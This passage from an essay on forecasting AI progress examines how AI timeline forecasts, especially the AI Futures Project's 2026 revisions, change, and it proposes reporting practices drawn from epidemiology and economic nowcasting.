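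Forecasters can also change what they are forecasting. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead announced in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts would from then on assume the fastest progress technically feasible. Until then, they had not settled whether to allow for government restrictions, and some of them had assumed there would be none. Under the new rule, a forecaster who had allowed two years for regulation would publish a date two years earlier without having learned anything about AI. A forecaster can also shift a saturation date without new evidence by changing the percentage of the ceiling that counts as saturation.

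A forecast can change because of new observations or because the forecaster interprets old ones differently, and these causes can be hard to separate. In February 2026, an analyst used an extended version of the ECI to estimate the time horizons of two new models from their scores on other benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 came out far ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex, largely because of one high score on ARC-AGI-2. Google then published results for Gemini 3.1 Pro on many benchmarks. Adding them made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and a programming benchmark look harder, which moved GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead even though neither it nor Claude Opus 4.6 had a new score. The Gemini results changed the estimates by changing how the analyst interpreted the two models' existing scores.

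On Metaculus, a site where many people forecast the same question, the median forecast can also change because different people are taking part, even if nobody has changed their mind. Two of its questions ask when AI will meet fixed criteria, one for a "weakly general" system and a stricter one for a general system that must, among other things, assemble a model car. The medians of both moved later, and one then moved back. Fixed criteria make it harder to change the target unnoticed, and the site displays the full history of the median, but the median comes with no explanation.

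### The April 2026 revision in detail

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists what changed before Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, about 18 months earlier. The group switched to METR's new task suite and added three recent models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one.

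Cutting the requirement by a factor of three removes about 1.6 doublings (log2(3)). If each doubling took four months, the cut alone would bring the date forward by about six months, a third of the shift. Kokotajlo's model does not assume a constant doubling time, so the true share may differ.

Dividing up the rest is harder because the effect of each change depends on the others. A simple extrapolation shows this, starting from METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, 63 minutes, and counting a working year as 2,000 hours. The table gives how long the horizon takes to reach the requirement.

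| Doubling time | Three-year requirement | One-year requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 69 months | 60 months |
| 4 months | 50 months | 44 months |

The two changes together save 25 months. If the forecaster lowers the requirement first, that step saves about nine months, but if the doubling time has already fallen, it saves only six. Both answers are correct, so a report should give the order of the steps or average the results over both orders. (All four waits are longer than Kokotajlo's own because his model expects growth to accelerate.)

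Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon that corresponds to an automated coder. This changed the model but not the forecast's target, because the definition of an automated coder stayed the same. The group attributed the shorter doubling time to METR's re-measured trend, new models that kept up the fast pace, and further analysis of existing data.

Kokotajlo said he lowered his requirement because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. The model was also one of the new points on the trend, so he counted the same evidence twice if it seemed impressive only because its horizon was long. His impression was additional evidence if the model was more useful than its measured horizon suggested. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, and the group does not mention any change in his requirement.

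By August the group wanted a method that depended less on this requirement, since nobody knew which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would do. Its preferred alternative uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then

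5 × log2((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which leads to May 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32, the full model's median value, adds only about four months.

The AI Futures Project got similar dates from this method, from a forecast based on revenue, and from its old forecast based on time horizons. Kokotajlo saw the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same few people had chosen the parameters for all three methods, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Three months later they moved their dates again, so the agreement had not been strong evidence.

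### Why revisions should be unpredictable

A forecaster who already expects to postpone a date by six months next quarter should postpone it now. Suppose M is the average of a forecaster's probability distribution for the date. For a rational forecaster,

expected value of the next M, given what is known now = present M

A forecast should already account for anything that could predict its next revision, including earlier revisions. The economist William Nordhaus built tests on this principle in 1987. Forecasters can check whether revisions average zero and whether each is uncorrelated with the one before. Fitted ceilings fail the first check because their revisions are upward on average.

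The rule that a rational forecaster's expected revision is zero applies to averages and probabilities, but not exactly to medians, which most AI forecasters publish. It also does not require revisions to go in both directions equally often. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening each year until it happens. Until then, its expected date is always ten years away. After a year without the event, the forecaster moves the expected date one year later, and will probably do so again the next year. The forecast is still rational because there was a 10% chance that the event would happen and make the date nine years earlier, so the expected revision was 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. Rational forecasts can therefore be postponed many times before an event happens. Checking a forecaster for bias requires forecasts of many events, including some that have happened.

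In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks many forecasters were repairing earlier failures to update when they revised in November 2026. He asks whether they really needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting about their own pace. If he is right, the revisions were predictable from public information. But it is easy to call a revision predictable after it happens. A prediction published in September that Lifland's median would soon drop by three years would have been much better evidence that the revisions were predictable.

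The group's four revisions are too few to show whether its revisions tend to go in one direction. Three went earlier and one went later, but if the direction were a coin toss, at least three out of four would agree 63% of the time. Even five revisions in a row in the same direction would happen by chance one time in sixteen. A correlation between successive revisions is also hard to establish, because with five pairs it has to exceed 0.88 to pass the usual 5% threshold. Adding Lifland's revisions to Kokotajlo's helps little, since both men respond to the same news.

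The size of revisions is another check. On average, a rational forecaster's squared revision equals the fall in the variance of the forecast. In the example of the 10% chance, the variance is 90. It stays at 90 after a year without the event but falls to zero if the event happens, so the expected fall is 9. The expected squared revision is 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 9², which is also 9. A forecaster whose dates move back and forth by years while the stated uncertainty hardly shrinks is probably overreacting.

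A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce the uncertainty about when an automated coder will arrive. The project replied that the uncertainty should fall in expectation but could easily rise, especially if the forecast date moved later, because slower growth in compute and staff would then spread the possibilities over more years. A single increase in uncertainty therefore doesn't indicate a mistake, but repeated increases would.

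### Practices from epidemiology and economics

The EPIFORGE 2020 guidelines are a 19-item checklist for reporting epidemic forecasts. Among other things, forecasters who follow it define what they are forecasting, say whether they made the forecast in real time or in retrospect, describe their data sources and processing, state the model's assumptions, explain the uncertainty, and compare the results with a benchmark model where possible. The checklist also encourages a time-stamped version number for results published as data. Luo's web page would not have met several of these items, especially the one on uncertainty. But the checklist is designed for a single forecast and has no item on explaining why a new forecast differs from the previous one.

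Economists have long dealt with revisions because statistical offices keep correcting their figures for past output and employment. The Federal Reserve Banks of Philadelphia and St. Louis archive earlier versions of the data, so a researcher can rerun an old forecast on the figures available when it was made. A similar archive for AI would keep METR's original time horizon for GPT-5 next to the later one, with the date of each. Without it, a later reader might blame a forecaster for missing a trend that was not yet in the data, or credit a model with predicting figures that were only published afterwards.

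The Federal Reserve Bank of New York goes further with its nowcast, an estimate of economic growth in the current quarter that it updates weekly. Its model predicts each data release in advance. When the release comes out, the effect on the growth estimate is

change in estimate = weight × (published value − predicted value)

The bank publishes these effects release by release and lists the effects of data revisions and re-estimated parameters separately. A release changes the forecast only to the extent that it differs from what was expected. By the same rule, a new AI model that lands exactly on the forecaster's expected trend should not bring the date forward, however impressive it is. One reason given in April was that new models had continued the fast trend since 2024. This was news to Kokotajlo to the extent that his earlier doubling time of 5.5 months had led him to expect slower progress.

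Revisions to a fitted S-curve are harder to split into separate contributions than revisions to the nowcast, because the curve is not linear. The forecaster can still do it by reproducing the old date from the old data and then making one change at a time: correcting the old values, adding the new ones, changing the model and finally changing the target. Each step's contribution is the amount it moves the date. The contributions add up exactly to the total revision, but their sizes depend on the order of the steps.

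Forecasters can also name the assumption that failed, which is more useful to a reader than a general statement that progress has been surprising. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author had expected AI's 50% time horizon to be about 4 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's suite, but now estimates that it is about 20 times as long. At four months per doubling, that fivefold error amounts to about nine months of progress.

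### A template for a saturation date

A forecaster could follow these practices by publishing a short table with every new saturation date. The invented entries below describe a quantity that follows a logistic curve, had an early doubling time of 12 months and stands at 100 in January 2027.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Ceiling, with 80% interval | 1,000 (400 to 6,000) |
| Share of the ceiling that counts as the end | 97% |
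| End date if there is such a ceiling | March 2035 (August 2033 to November 2037) |
| Probability that no ceiling is visible | 35% |
| Earlier dates | September 2032, published in January 2026 for a share of 90% |
| Corrected old data | 3 months later |
| New data | 7 months later |
| Changed model | 2 months earlier |
| Changed target (97% instead of 90%) | 22 months later |
| Score of the previous forecast | Forecast for January 2027: 97; actual value: 100; exponential forecast: 105 |

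The end date has moved 30 months later, but 22 of those months come from the new definition of the end and only seven come from new data. It would therefore be misleading to report the whole shift as a sign that growth will last much longer than expected.

The probability that no ceiling is visible covers futures in which growth does not level off in any way the fitted curve can capture, because the data look exponential or a later wave takes over. The forecaster can estimate it by refitting the curve to many simulated data sets, counting how often there is no finite ceiling, and adding an allowance for later waves. Omitting this probability makes the date look much more certain than it is. March 2035 is the median only if there is a ceiling, so the overall chance that growth has ended by then is half of the 65% chance of a ceiling, or about 33%.

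Nobody can score an end date in the 2030s yet, so the template scores a nearer forecast from the same curve and compares it with a simple alternative. In the example, the logistic forecast was off by three units and the exponential forecast by five. This slight advantage comes from a single forecast and could easily be due to measurement error. Readers would learn much more from ten such comparisons.

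Forecasts also need fixed scoring rules. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Jason Lee, 2026) describes how the *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, graded its own ten forecasts from the year before, counting two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. A forecast with several conditions had to meet all of them. But this year's edition ends with the forecast "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to grade it fairly.

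The AI Futures Project also grades its own forecast by estimating how fast events are moving compared with its scenario, *AI 2027*. It put the pace at about 65% of the scenario's in April 2026 and at 70% to 90% in August. Some of that change could come from the method, because in August the group dropped some older predictions and began to grade AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models. Listing the grades under both methods would have shown how much of the change came from the new method.

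### Frequent updates and overreaction

One objection to frequent updates is that they invite people to overreact. After the November revisions, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Kokotajlo as "scared, sad, and angry" and described a rapid rise in alarm among people who worry about AI takeover. Zvi thinks the revisions went in the right direction but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

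Outsiders also had little evidence for the alarm. A forecaster who used the low end of METR's range for the speedup would have had much less reason to revise. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least shows readers where they have to rely on its judgement. Other forecasters who use confidential data should publish a similar table.

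Updating less often would not solve the problem. Each revision would be larger, and between revisions people would rely on dates that the forecaster no longer believed. Newspapers misread the December 2025 revision even though the same model had been on display for the previous eight months. They lacked a breakdown of the change that they could print next to the new date.

A regular schedule helps because a forecaster who publishes only after striking news will show readers mostly large revisions and few uneventful quarters. The AI Futures Project plans quarterly updates, but it rushed out its November one because of METR's report. The group could reasonably label such an update as unscheduled and repeat the calculation at the next regular date, using any evidence that has appeared since. That would include Naam's argument, made later in November, that time horizons on real research work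 at OpenAI had grown much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. If the group decides not to change its dates in response, it should explain why in the next update.
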